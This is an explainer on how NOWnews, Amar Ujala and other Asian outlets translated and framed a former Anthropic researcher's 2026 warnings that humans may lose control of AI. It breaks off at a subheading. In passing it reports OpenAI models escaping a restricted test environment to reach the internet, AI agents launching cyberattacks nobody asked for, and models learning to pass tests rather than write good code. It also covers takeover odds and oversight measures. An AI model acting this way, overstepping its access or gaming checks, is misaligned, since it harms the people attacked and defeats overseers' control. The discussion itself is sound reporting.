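# How NOWnews, Amar Ujala and other Asian media reported Jacob Coxon's warning that humans cannot control AI

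## Who Jacob Coxon is and what he said

Jacob Coxon is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, he warned mainly of a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. News outlets across Asia covered the story, including NOWnews in Taiwan and Amar Ujala in India.

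The statements that made Coxon famous are short, so they are easy to quote and to distort. A translator might turn "could" into "will", or a headline writer might credit Coxon with somebody else's forecast.

### Career and reasons for leaving

Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies, according to *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026), an article on the American culture site BroBible. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. Developers have the model predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its predictions. They repeat this an enormous number of times on very large amounts of data. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but much of its raw ability comes from pretraining. Pretraining researchers therefore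 get an early view of the strength of the next frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

In *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a report on the October hearing published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Gao (高) described Coxon as a capabilities researcher, meaning someone whose job is to make models stronger. He can speak from experience about the pace of progress and about daily habits inside two leading laboratories. Keeping a strong model under control is the subject of a different specialty, alignment research, and Coxon works close to that field but not in it.

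Journalists also disagreed about his standing. Italiano's headline called him a "Top Anthropic Researcher". Associated Press reporter Anthony Izaguirre, in ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), described him as an engineer who was little known until posts about his departure caught the world's attention. The second description is safer, because Coxon became prominent by resigning and did not speak as one of the company's leaders.

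The accounts agree that Coxon left mainly because of the race between AI companies. Booth (2026) interviewed him for TIME in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* and summarized his reason as a belief that the race puts humanity at risk. Jeong (정, 2026), in *앤트로픽 전 연구원 "이대로면 인류가 AI 통제 못할 수도"*, reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24 that Coxon, on leaving, faulted Anthropic and OpenAI for competing on speed without adequately addressing safety.

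### The resignation post

Coxon announced his departure on X. The Associated Press described a series of posts, together called "the resignation post" here. According to a Wallstreetcn headline dated 14 September, it had more than 100 million views.

Coxon's warning includes the claim that AI companies are gambling with human lives. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), a report for Fortune, attributed the word "gambling" to Coxon and applied it to AI companies in general. The charge is about conduct, and someone could accept it while thinking the odds of disaster quite low, since even a one-in-a-hundred risk can be reckless if everybody's life is at stake. It applies equally to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which has always presented safety as its founding purpose. In Jeong's account, Coxon made the same complaint about both former employers and did not rank them.

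The most widely repeated claim was that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Journalists differed over whose belief this is. Italiano wrote that Coxon had warned that the *laboratories* believe it, while Gao presented it as Coxon's own warning about how fast AI is developing. In Italiano's account, Coxon was reporting what people inside the companies think, which they could confirm or deny, whereas in Gao's he was making a forecast whose worth depends on his reasons. Both accounts are probably right. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, a newsletter on the aftermath, gave his concern that AI "could kill us all" as the reason he quit, so he evidently shared the fear that he ascribed to others. But a report that includes only his forecast omits the more newsworthy claim that the people building AI hold this view themselves.

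Italiano's headline changed the looser phrase "the end of the decade" to "By 2030", which is a fair reading, though most people would count the decade as ending in December 2029. The word "could" matters more, because it means the event is possible but gives no probability. A reader who concludes that an Anthropic researcher predicted human extinction by 2030 has overstated the quoted words.

The Information reported that another Anthropic employee, an AI safety specialist, had given an extinction estimate, the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI will kill all humans within a given period. The specialist's willingness to give one lends some support to the claim that people inside the laboratories take the danger seriously. But the figure is one colleague's, not Coxon's, and any article that combines it with "the end of the decade" presents a forecast that neither person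 made.

Reports date the resignation to 7, 8 or 9 September. Monday, 7 September is the best supported, because Italiano, writing on Wednesday the 9th, placed the public resignation on "Monday". The 9th is too late in American time, because Wallstreetcn had a story about the resignation online at 10:47 that morning in China, when it was still the evening of 8 September in New York. Much of the early coverage, including the TIME interview, is dated the 9th. The 8th may simply reflect the time difference, since noon on Monday in California is already Tuesday in Taipei.

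### The October warning

Coxon gave the October warning in spoken testimony on 5 October to the council's Committee of the Whole, a sitting of all 51 members and the first such sitting since 2022. He appeared at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that he came voluntarily and in person. Two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

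In his central statement, Coxon told the council, "On the current path, I think it is more likely than not that humanity ..." Gioino, Stan and the Associated Press all printed this wording.

Coxon called losing control "more likely than not", a probability above one half, but said only that extinction "could" follow. His forecast is for "the current path", so it assumes that nobody changes course. A person could accept every word and still expect humanity to survive. If, for illustration, the chance of losing control were 60% and the chance that extinction followed were 25%, the chance of extinction by that route would be 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. Coxon's sentence includes no figure for the second step. A headline that gives human extinction a better-than-even chance applies to extinction the probability he gave only for losing control.

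Even in English, reports altered Coxon's wording within a day. *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*, published by the Brooklyn news site BKReader, has humanity losing control "of" these AIs rather than "to" them, and replaces "I think" with an ellipsis. Losing control *of* a machine means failing to restrain it, while losing control *to* it suggests that the machine ends up in charge. Three outlets have "to", so it is the better reading. Readers can read the full text of the hearing for free in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, though BetaNYC advises checking the video before quoting.

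Coxon also made a second, blunter statement about control. Both Jeong and Gao reported him as telling the council that people do not yet know how to control any AI system. This claim covers systems in use now, including the chatbots on people's phones, whereas the "more likely than not" sentence is about the future. Gao's fuller account softens the claim somewhat, because in it Coxon went on to say that nobody has *full* control of the systems, and that nobody understands what drives them or why they behave as they do. He preferred to speak of growing AI systems than of building them. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project, used the same image, telling the council that the systems are "trained or grown; they're not really designed". Engineers write the training procedure, but the finished model's workings come out of the training and are not written line by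 line, so engineers have no blueprint to consult when a model does something odd.

Put that way, the claim is easier to defend and less alarming, since people live with many things they cannot fully control. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, an interview from 10 September, Coxon said that AI is safe to use today but could threaten humanity as it grows more powerful. So by his account, incomplete control is not yet a catastrophe. It becomes one when the systems are powerful enough that a failure cannot be corrected.

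According to Gao, Coxon told the council that all the AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, which Coxon defined as AI better than people at every task. He expected next year's models to be very strong, and he thought the industry was close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable. If that happens, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and there is less time to learn how to control the systems.

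On this last point, Coxon could draw on his own work. Gioino reported that toward the end of his time at Anthropic, Coxon saw his job as an effort to "automate" himself and thought the models were nearly able to do it. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies, adding, "And people do not check it that carefully anymore." This part of his testimony deserves the most weight as evidence because it describes working practice he was in a position to see. But it is also a general remark about several companies from one former employee, and it leaves open how much checking there used to be and how much is enough.

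He blamed a startup mentality of moving fast and fixing things later. He told the council that this approach suits a photo-sharing app but "does not work for building the most powerful technology ever built."

Coxon's reasoning is coherent, but his conclusion is still a judgement. He argues that we lack full control of AI and that the systems are getting stronger quickly. To reach a figure above one half, one must also believe that methods of control will improve more slowly than the models and that the companies will press on regardless. Someone who expects alignment research to catch up, or expects governments or the companies to slow things down, can accept both of Coxon's premises and arrive at a much lower number. Coxon himself left room for this view. The Associated Press reported him as saying that AI could have tremendous upsides, and that matters are likely to spiral out of control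 without transparency and safeguards. He also called for slower work on frontier models and gave a qualified welcome to a kill switch, which would immediately shut down an AI system that behaved dangerously.

At the same hearing, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", which is still alarming but lower than Coxon's estimate of more than one half. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their systems already improve people's lives and that they are intent on safety. When Menin asked them to quantify the worst case, they could not. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." The companies disputed Coxon's picture of their culture far more than his claim that the danger exists.

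The October warning differs from the September post. In September Coxon gave a deadline for everyone's death but no probability. In October he gave a rough probability that humans would lose control of AI, with death as one possible result, and the quoted sentence has no date. Jeong also reported that Coxon had said in a recent interview that people broadly agree the next one to two years will be decisive for humanity, but did not name the interviewer. That remark is about how long people have to act, and it should not be read as setting a deadline for extinction earlier than the end of the decade.

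### Sequence of events in 2026

- **7 September:** Coxon announces on X that he has left Anthropic.
- **9 September:** TIME publishes Booth's interview with him.
- **10 September:** CBS News publishes its interview. By that evening in New York, Wallstreetcn has a story in which a senior Pentagon official dismisses the warning as fear of change.
- **Mid-September:** Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI say they agree that AI development needs to slow down. The Associated Press dates this to the days after the resignation.
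- **17 September:** Coxon speaks to Geoff Bennett in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), after OpenAI discloses six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.
- **5 October:** Coxon testifies to the New York City Council. The hearing opens at 11:00 and runs for about ten hours.
- **6 October, 08:12 in Seoul:** iNews24 publishes Jeong's report in Korean. In New York it is 19:12 on 5 October, and the hearing is still going on.

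## How NOWnews reported the October warning

NOWnews (今日新聞) is a Chinese-language news site in Taiwan that covers topics including politics, baseball, pets and horoscopes. Its app has an AI voice that reads out more than 600 news items a day. Nobody follows that many stories in full, so much of the audience will know most of them only by their headlines.

Xu (徐, 2026) reported the October warning in *AI失控「人類恐10年內滅絕」？* at 11:43 on 6 October, Taipei time (23:43 on 5 October in New York, the day of the hearing). The Associated Press had published its report seven hours earlier, and Jeong's Korean article had been online for four and a half hours, so Coxon's main statements were already in circulation. No reprint of the full NOWnews article has turned up; the only evidence of how the site handled the story is therefore the headline, a cut-off summary, the byline and the keywords.

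In the summary, Coxon warns "again" (再度), with no mention of where he spoke. He probably spoke at the New York hearing, given the hour and one of the keywords, "AI regulatory measures". Stan reported that the council was weighing ten AI bills that day.

### The headline, part by part

The full NOWnews headline is AI失控「人類恐10年內滅絕」？前OpenAI研究員：我們根本控制不了. A close English translation is "AI out of control: 'humanity may die out within 10 years'? Former OpenAI researcher: we simply cannot control it."

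| Headline | Literal meaning | What Coxon said or did |
|---|---|---|
| AI失控 | AI goes, or has gone, out of control | "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" |
| 「人類恐10年內滅絕」？ | "humanity may die out within 10 years"? | "it could end in human extinction", with no date |
| 前OpenAI研究員： | former OpenAI researcher: | left OpenAI in July 2026 and Anthropic in September |
| 我們根本控制不了 | we simply cannot control it | told the council that people do not yet know how to control any AI system |

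Chinese verbs have no tense, and the headline has no word for "if", so AI失控 can be read as a statement that AI has already gone out of control or as a condition, meaning that humanity may die out within ten years if it does. The conditional reading is much milder and closer to Coxon, who said extinction could follow a loss of control.

The character 恐 literally means "fear". In headlines it works like "may", but only for unwelcome events, and the writer need not name anyone who is afraid. It matches Coxon's "could" well because neither word indicates how likely the event is.

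The question mark stands outside the closing quotation mark, so the question comes from the newsroom and not from the person quoted. The headline doesn't say who made the quoted claim that humanity might die out within ten years. It attributes only the words after the colon, that we simply cannot control AI, to a former OpenAI researcher, and it prints them without quotation marks. Most readers will assume that one person said both. The second half also reads as an answer to the first. The question mark lets NOWnews avoid asserting the ten-year claim, but it does little to make the claim less alarming.

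The headline's "former OpenAI researcher" is accurate but omits Anthropic, the company whose staff Coxon was leaving when he became news. He was at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026, as TechSpot (2026) reported, and then at Anthropic for about two months. Zeng (曾, 2026), in Newtalk's *AI真的會「殺死人類」？*, wrote that he moved to Anthropic because he believed it took safety more seriously, and left because he did not want to take part in a race toward self-improving AI. Without Anthropic, the story looks like an OpenAI veteran's complaint about OpenAI. If a headline has room for only one employer, there is a case for OpenAI, since he spent three years there and most readers will know ChatGPT. But a headline can name both, as ETtoday's *前OpenAI研究員轉戰Anthropic後離職* (2026) does ("Former OpenAI researcher moves to Anthropic, then quits"). The NOWnews summary also names both, so only people who read just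 the headline miss the Anthropic connection.

### "Cannot" and "do not yet know how"

The summary's claim is narrower than the headline's. In it, Coxon says the leading AI companies still do not know how to stop models from forming something their developers did not set. The text breaks off before the noun, which is almost certainly "goals".

A model's goals come from training. Developers reward some outputs and correct others, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies scored well. Those may be the tendencies the developers wanted, or they may only look the same on the training examples. If developers reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, it might learn to write good code or just to get past the tests, and the developers can't tell which from the scores alone.

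A company that failed to prevent this could still control the model by limiting its access, monitoring it and shutting it down if necessary. Those measures might not work against a far stronger model, but that claim would need its own argument. The headline could therefore be wrong even if the summary is entirely right. The headline also replaces "leading AI companies" with "we", which might mean the companies, the researchers or everybody.

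The biggest change is from "still do not know how" (至今仍不知道如何) to "simply cannot". The first describes what people knew at the time and allows that someone might later find a way. The second may mean the same thing, or it may mean that nobody ever will.

Chinese grammar allows both readings. The ending 不了 turns "control" into "unable to control" without specifying a time. The word 根本 strengthens a negative to "simply not" or "not at all", which makes readers more likely to take the inability as permanent.

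Coxon's own words suggest instead that he thinks control may be possible. Jeong's Korean version of the testimony keeps both "yet" (아직) and "do not know how". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Coxon said in September that "we don't yet know how to safely control them", and that nobody yet knows whether a solution will come in time if the racing goes on. Worrying about whether a solution will come in time implies that there may be one. His call for slower work on frontier models depends on this, since extra time is useful only if the problem is solvable. If control were impossible in principle, the sensible advice would be never to build such systems.

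In NOWnews's defence, if nobody knows how to control a system, then for now nobody can control it reliably. Coxon also applied his remark to *any* AI system, and 根本 conveys some of that breadth. A reader who takes 控制不了 to mean "cannot at present" has understood him well enough. But NOWnews could have made "at present" explicit with one character, 還 ("yet" or "still"), and 我們還控制不了 ("we still can't control it") is shorter than what it printed.

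### How compiled reports work

Xu's byline includes 綜合報導, which marks an article compiled from other outlets' reporting. Taiwanese newsrooms use the label for much of their foreign news. A reporter selects material from agencies and foreign outlets, translates it and combines it into one story. The picture may also be reused. The file address of the one with Xu's article suggests it had been on the site since February 2023, whereas Jeong's article has a Reuters photograph of Coxon at the hearing.

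The label shows that a reporter drew on other people's work, but not whose. Dong (董, 2026), in ETtoday's *AI恐讓人類滅亡！*, credited Forbes for President Trump's remark that he was not worried about extinction, but gave no source for the paragraphs about Coxon. ETtoday's earlier article on the resignation has the same label and cites no news outlet. SunMedia's *前AI研究員示警* (2026), "compiled from foreign wires", names neither the wires nor Coxon. Zeng, whose article also has the label, credited The Wall Street Journal and Axios.

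Two compiled reports disagree about what Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, said in his public response to Coxon's resignation, and neither gives a source that readers could check. According to ETtoday, he said that Anthropic has no solution to the problem of aligning superintelligence, that is, of making such a system reliably want what people want. This would mean that the company might be building something it does not know how to make safe. According to SunMedia, he said that Anthropic has no clear plan for preventing superintelligence from emerging, which the article defines as a state in which AI's abilities exceed human control. That version implies that the company is trying to prevent superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with racing to build it. ETtoday's version also fits Hubinger's job much better.

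Dong and Zeng differ in a similar way on self-improvement. Dong attributed to Coxon the view that some models can already improve their own abilities, while Zeng wrote that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, systems that can do this are getting closer.

Compiling is still useful because it gives people a foreign story in their own language within hours, and it can be accurate. Zeng put Coxon's warning about 2030 and Hubinger's ten-year estimate in separate paragraphs and attributed each to the right man. The danger is that compiling puts statements by different people side by side, and the headline writer then has to fit them into a couple of dozen characters.

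### Where the ten years came from

NOWnews had already printed a ten-year figure on 10 September, at 10:21 Taipei time, when Shen (沈, 2026) reported in *「AI可能導致全人類滅亡」！* that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%. Neither the headline nor the summary names the researcher, but the estimate and the employer match Hubinger. The headline, summary and keywords also omit Coxon, although his resignation had set off the discussion. NOWnews's headlines gave the ten-year figure a month before they mentioned the "former OpenAI researcher".

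The September headline translates roughly as "'AI may lead to the death of all humanity'! AI giant's employee: chance of extinction within 10 years tops 10%". It is more exact than the October headline because it attributes the estimate to someone and includes a number. The 恐 in the October headline could mean a chance of one in ten or nine in ten. Both headlines contain 10年內滅絕 ("extinct within 10 years"), but the October one omits the probability and the Anthropic employee, and the only person it mentions as a source is a former OpenAI researcher. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he gave his estimate, so a reader who used the OpenAI label to trace the ten-year figure would start at the wrong company.

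Reporters have quoted Coxon using several time spans, but not ten years. In his resignation post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, he wrote "by the end of the decade". (Zeteo and NPR both date the post to Tuesday, 8 September, which is therefore a better date for the resignation than the 7th.) Zeng also quoted him as saying that things might be out of control by the end of next year if governments do not step in and the industry does not slow down together. Jeong reported his remark that the next one to two years will be decisive. The Associated Press report of the hearing contains no ten-year figure from anyone.

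The headline's ten-year span is about three times as long as the one in Coxon's post, which was a little over three years, from October 2026 to the end of 2029. Anything that could happen by 2029 could also happen by 2036, so Coxon would have to agree with the quoted sentence as far as it goes. The error is attributing it to him, which makes his warning less urgent.

Hubinger may have had nothing to do with the ten-year figure. The Chinese 十年 means both "ten years" and "decade", so a hurried translator could easily turn "by the end of the decade" into "within ten years". This had already happened in Taiwan by 11 September, when udn Global's *AI末日時刻即將來臨？* (2026) described Coxon's post in its headline as the one about "killing everyone within 10 years". A SunMedia headline from the day before also had a former AI researcher warning of a devastating threat within ten years. Xu could have picked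 up the figure from coverage like this.

The other mistake appears clearly in *控兩大AI巨頭拿人類當賭注* (2026), from SETN, another Taiwanese news site. In the headline, "the one who quit" reveals that the odds of extinction within ten years have soared, but the article's summary attributes the estimate to Hubinger. SETN had correctly distinguished the two men's claims in the summary of an earlier article, *AI滅絕人類？* (2026), which links 2030 to Coxon's account of what researchers believe and ten years to Hubinger.

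The NOWnews figure more likely came from Hubinger's estimate, mainly because the site had already used the same phrase for it. The word "extinct" is weaker evidence than it looks, since Coxon also spoke of extinction in October. He may have mentioned ten years in an answer that no one reported, which the hearing transcript could confirm or rule out. Based on the reporting so far, though, Coxon did not set the deadline that the headline attributes to him.

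## How Amar Ujala covered the warning and asked who sets AI's limits

Amar Ujala (अमर उजाला) is a Hindi-language Indian daily newspaper. Between 9 and 14 September 2026, its website ran at least six articles about Coxon's resignation and its aftermath. In the earliest, the paper asked whether AI would wipe people out. By 13 September it was asking how fast companies should develop AI, and in a headline the next day it called governments unconcerned.

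In news reports and explainers, Amar Ujala came close to asking who should set limits on AI. No copy of an October editorial on the subject has been found, so its argument, its use of Coxon and any mention of India are unknown. The September articles are the best evidence of how the paper treated the question, but they all predate the New York hearing, so they cover the resignation post and not the October warning.

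### News reports, explainers and editorials

In a news report, the writer describes events and attributes opinions to the people who hold them. In an explainer, the writer does this by answering a list of questions, and the choice of questions can influence readers as much as the answers do.

An editorial gives the newspaper's opinion rather than one journalist's, so it is usually unsigned. Its writer can blame a government or call for a law without quoting anybody. *इंसानी नियंत्रण से बाहर जा रहा एआई* (2026) ("AI slipping out of human control"), from Deshbandhu, another Hindi newspaper, is labelled सम्पादकीय ("editorial") and credited to a desk instead of a writer, as editorials usually are.

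Amar Ujala's main September articles carried journalists' bylines and appeared in the world and technology sections. In principle, the opinions in them belong to the people quoted. It is harder to tell whose opinion a headline expresses, because an editor can include a judgement without attributing it to anyone.

### The explainer of 9 September

The earliest of the articles is Amar Ujala's *क्या एआई इंसानों को ही खत्म कर देगा* (2026), by Riya Dubey of the paper's special desk. The full headline translates as "Explainer: will AI wipe out humans themselves, and why has an Anthropic researcher's claim increased the world's concern?" The summary lists three questions for the article to answer: what the researcher said, how Anthropic replied, and what warnings leading experts had given before.

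Those are sensible questions. The second covers the company's side, and the third shows readers that the researcher was not the first person to worry about this. But at this stage the story was about whether to believe an alarming claim, and neither the headline nor the summary names Coxon, a cause of the danger or a remedy.

Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, but the Hindi headline uses कर देगा, a plain future meaning "will". The English title on the same page, "Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?", is milder. The Hindi headline is only a question, but a reader who answers it with "probably not" has not disagreed with Coxon, who never said that AI would kill everyone.

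The word "claim" (दावा) is also slightly misleading, because Coxon described other people's views before giving his own. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his resignation post at more length than most outlets did. In the post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but "express fear privately". He then gave his own opinion that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

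Much of Coxon's post is therefore testimony about his colleagues, and one of them quickly confirmed it. Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers went public that night, including Evan Hubinger, whose reply began "Jacob is correct here". Dubey's summary mentions only "an AI researcher's statement", which makes Coxon look more isolated than he was.

By the next day the paper had begun to connect the resignation with competition between companies. A menu link to its 10 September article reads एआई की अंधी दौड़ ("AI's blind race"), and the article's web address mentions the researcher's resignation and a race to superintelligence.

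### The report of 13 September

Coxon had written that executives were more frightened in private than in public. Within a week, some of them were voicing their fears publicly. Prashant Tiwari of Amar Ujala's world desk reported this in *एआई की बेलगाम रफ्तार* (2026), whose headline begins "Tech giants troubled by AI's unbridled pace".

The main figure in Tiwari's report is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had published a blog post asking for slower development of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Tiwari also mentioned Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the US senator Bernie Sanders, and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who now advises Anthropic. Tiwari wrote that the question was no longer only how fast AI can advance, but also how fast it should.

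In Tiwari's account, Amodei expected great benefits from AI, including major advances against serious diseases within five to ten years. He also warned of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic disruption. He blamed commercial competition, which can push companies into a "race to the bottom" that makes AI less safe. He argued that a somewhat slower pace would give society time to prepare without halting progress.

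The Hindi wording suits that position well. The headline's word for "unbridled", बेलगाम, literally means "without a rein", and Tiwari asks in the first subheading why a rein on the speed is necessary. A rider uses a rein to slow and steer a horse that is meant to keep moving, and the image also raises the question of who should hold the rein.

Amodei's answer was a plan in three parts:

1. Independent evaluators get permanent access to a company's systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety measures, report incidents, and assess a model's alignment during training. Anthropic said it would do this itself, and Amodei asked other frontier companies to do the same.
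2. Shared safety standards and limits on AI development come next, by agreement, so that the speed of progress is under collective oversight.
3. Countries coordinate better worldwide.

The first part of the plan is the most concrete. An evaluator inside the company could notice a problem before release, while an outsider who tests only the finished model has to guess at much of what happened during its development. Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in outside evaluators. Tiwari does not say who would choose them or what would happen if they found a breach.

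The second part, about limits (सीमाओं in the Hindi), is much vaguer. Tiwari reported that Amodei wanted agreement on limits, but did not say who would have to agree, how the limits would be set, or what would happen to a company that crossed one.

### What the headline did with Amodei's fear

The second half of Tiwari's headline translates as "all say with one voice: if control slips, the internet will be taken over". The mention of the internet refers to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed. During testing, some of its models got out of their restricted environment, connected to the internet and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models.

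Amar Ujala reports that Amodei thought it would be dangerous to dismiss the incident as a minor lapse. A group of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human supervision, had launched cyberattacks with almost fanatical devotion. Nobody had told them to, and the attacks had nothing to do with their original task. If capabilities kept growing at the same rate, he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could carry out something like a takeover of the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

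That warning is more specific than Coxon's and concerns a nearer period, between March and September 2027. It is also about a smaller disaster, so a person could find it convincing and still think human extinction very unlikely.

The headline's explicit condition, "if control slips", makes it clearer than NOWnews's AI失控. But Amodei's condition was that capabilities keep growing at the same rate. The headline also changes "could" to "will", drops the time span and attributes the forecast to everyone. Altman and Musk each wrote a short post supporting an appeal for slower development. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Tiwari attributed the forecast about the internet to Amodei alone.

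Another mistake in the report is worse because it reverses what AI employees wanted. Tiwari wrote that more than 1,000 of them had asked for frontier AI to be deliberately sped up (जानबूझकर गति देने), and that Amodei supported them, when they had almost certainly asked for restraint. The claim makes no sense in a report about Amodei asking for the opposite. Tiwari probably mistranslated the English verb "to pace", which means to keep something to a steady speed. Its nearest Hindi noun is गति, but गति देना, "to give speed", normally means to accelerate. The keywords of an Amar Ujala article from the following day include "ai pace the frontier", which supports this explanation.

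### How much of Coxon was left

The report mentions Coxon in one sentence, under the last of its five subheadings, "From resignations to political pressure". In that sentence, he accuses companies of gambling with their own safety and the world's in a race to build systems that "may be difficult" (मुश्किल हो सकता है) to control later.

This is much milder than what Coxon wrote, because his "don't yet know how" is stronger than "may be difficult". The sentence also leaves out death and the end of the decade, and it replaces people's lives with their "safety" (सुरक्षा). Tiwari's sentence made Coxon sound more cautious than he was, whereas NOWnews's October headline had made him sound more absolute. But its verb, आरोप लगाया ("accused"), suits a charge about how companies behave.

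Amar Ujala gives Coxon little space and reports mainly on proposals from the companies he had accused. Its main authority on both the danger and the remedy is Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Coxon had just left. This may be fair, since Amodei can change how Anthropic works and Coxon no longer can, but it means readers learned about the limits from people whose companies would have to follow them.

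A second article from the same day, Amar Ujala's *एआई खत्म कर सकता है इंसानियत?* (2026) ("Can AI end humanity?"), presents the extinction warning as Amodei's. Its full headline attributes the warning to Anthropic's chief executive and advertises a guide to his three-step safety plan. Coxon appears only in the keywords. The headline has a question mark after the claim that AI can end humanity, but the page's social media description omits it, making the claim a statement.

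### Two explanations on 14 September

Amar Ujala's *मानवता के लिए बढ़ा खतरा* (2026) appeared at 05:40 the next morning. The full headline translates as "Danger to humanity grows: the companies making AI are warning, but governments are unconcerned". The byline credits The New York Times, so readers could tell where the reporting came from, which they couldn't do with most of Taiwan's compiled reports.

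In the summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies stress the need for safety measures and Altman raises the possibility of slower development, while President Trump gives priority to keeping America's lead over China. The US government is the only one in the summary, so the headline's plural, "governments" (सरकारें), goes well beyond it. The page's social media description is more exact, contrasting the companies' own warnings with Trump's statement that it is necessary to stay ahead of China.

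"Unconcerned" (बेफिक्र, literally "without worry") is also a doubtful description of Trump's position. A president who wants to beat China is worried about losing, and a link at the top of the page reads "Trump lashes out at those spreading fear of AI", which suggests hostility to the warnings rather than indifference. The distinction matters because somebody who had not thought about the danger might change course after hearing a good argument, whereas somebody who thinks slowing down would hand victory to a rival needs a reason to believe the rival will slow down too.

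The headline is also somewhat at odds with Amar Ujala's report from the previous day, whose summary lists governments among those seriously debating the pace of AI. Readers would expect such a sweeping judgement in an editorial. The complaint has some merit when applied to Washington at the time, but a claim about governments in general needed evidence from more than one country.

The other article of 14 September, Amar Ujala's *इंसानों को खत्म कर सकता है एआई* (2026) ("AI can wipe out humans"), appeared at 17:23. Kirtivardhan Mishra asked how this fear had brought Anthropic and OpenAI together and whether AI's rapid pace would now stop. In the summary, the newspaper asked why Altman, Amodei and Musk had united after the researcher's resignation and the warnings, and promised to give their full plan for slowing AI.

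The timing fits, but the resignation was probably not the whole cause. Amar Ujala reported on 13 September that Anthropic had already discussed slowing or temporarily pausing development in June, and that Altman had suggested, either before then or since, that companies might have to slow down voluntarily. The employees' appeal also came before Amodei's post. Tiwari named the behaviour of AI agents as an important reason for Amodei's concern. The idea was not new to the three rivals, though Coxon's post may well have made it easier for them to agree in public, or made silence more awkward.

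The word "together" also overstates the cooperation Tiwari described. He reported public statements of support and a promise by OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators, but no joint commitment to train models more slowly.

Mishra's headline and summary leave out Coxon's name, and the article's keywords misspell it as "jacob cookson". The paper had spelled it correctly the day before, in both Hindi (जैकब कॉक्सन) and English. Someone searching the site for "Coxon" could easily miss the article.

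### The argument for limits

Taken together, the September articles contain most of an argument for limits that no company sets alone. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them.
2. Commercial competition pushes companies to move faster than is safe.
3. A company in that position will not slow down enough by itself.
4. Therefore companies need shared limits, with outsiders to check that they keep to them.

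The Hugging Face incident gives the first premise some support, because it is evidence that OpenAI's restrictions failed in at least one set of tests and that agents did harmful things nobody had asked for. But one incident does not show a trend, and Tiwari relied on Amodei's judgement for that.

The second premise is better supported than it may seem, because Amodei and Coxon both blamed competition but had different reasons for speaking. Coxon was accusing the companies, while Amodei was admitting a weakness in an industry he helps lead. This is still testimony from two people with ties to the same company, and Amodei said only that competition *can* have this effect.

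Amar Ujala's report offers little evidence for the third premise, and some of it points the other way. Anthropic announced its evaluator scheme without waiting for its rivals, but a company can let outsiders watch without slowing down. Altman's remark about slowing down voluntarily is closer to a counterexample, though as Tiwari reported it, he was talking about something companies might have to do.

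Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion still needs an authority that can enforce a limit. In the articles, companies offer to set limits, but they cannot bind one another, and a firm outside any agreement could ignore it. Governments could impose a limit, and the 14 September headline implies that they should by calling them unconcerned. But Tiwari's account of Amodei's plan gives governments no definite task, the summary of the 14 September article proposes none, and the articles describe a government that has the power to impose limits but prefers to race.

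None of these articles on frontier AI mentions India in its headline or summary, and Tiwari's report leads with the views of people who run American companies. On 14 September, however, Amar Ujala's business section carried *एआई के बढ़ते प्रयोग* (2026) ("The growing use of AI"), in which Anil Kumar Lahoti, chairman of India's telecom regulator, said AI could transform phone networks but needed safeguards, human oversight and the right approach to governance.

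Lahoti was discussing networks and fraud, not extinction, and a telecom regulator has no say over how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model. Still, his remarks are evidence that at least some governments were concerned about AI. They also fit the approach an Indian authority is most likely to take, which is to regulate how companies use AI in India, but the decisions that worried Coxon are made in American laboratories.

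## How other Asian outlets translated and framed the warning

NOWnews and Amar Ujala both changed how certain Coxon sounded, and other Asian outlets often changed his deadline. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, reports available in Taiwan gave the deadline as before 2030, within ten years, or before the end of the century.

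A handful of articles can show how one sentence was translated, but they are far too few to describe the Asian press, let alone what people in Korea, Thailand or India think about AI.

### One deadline, three dates

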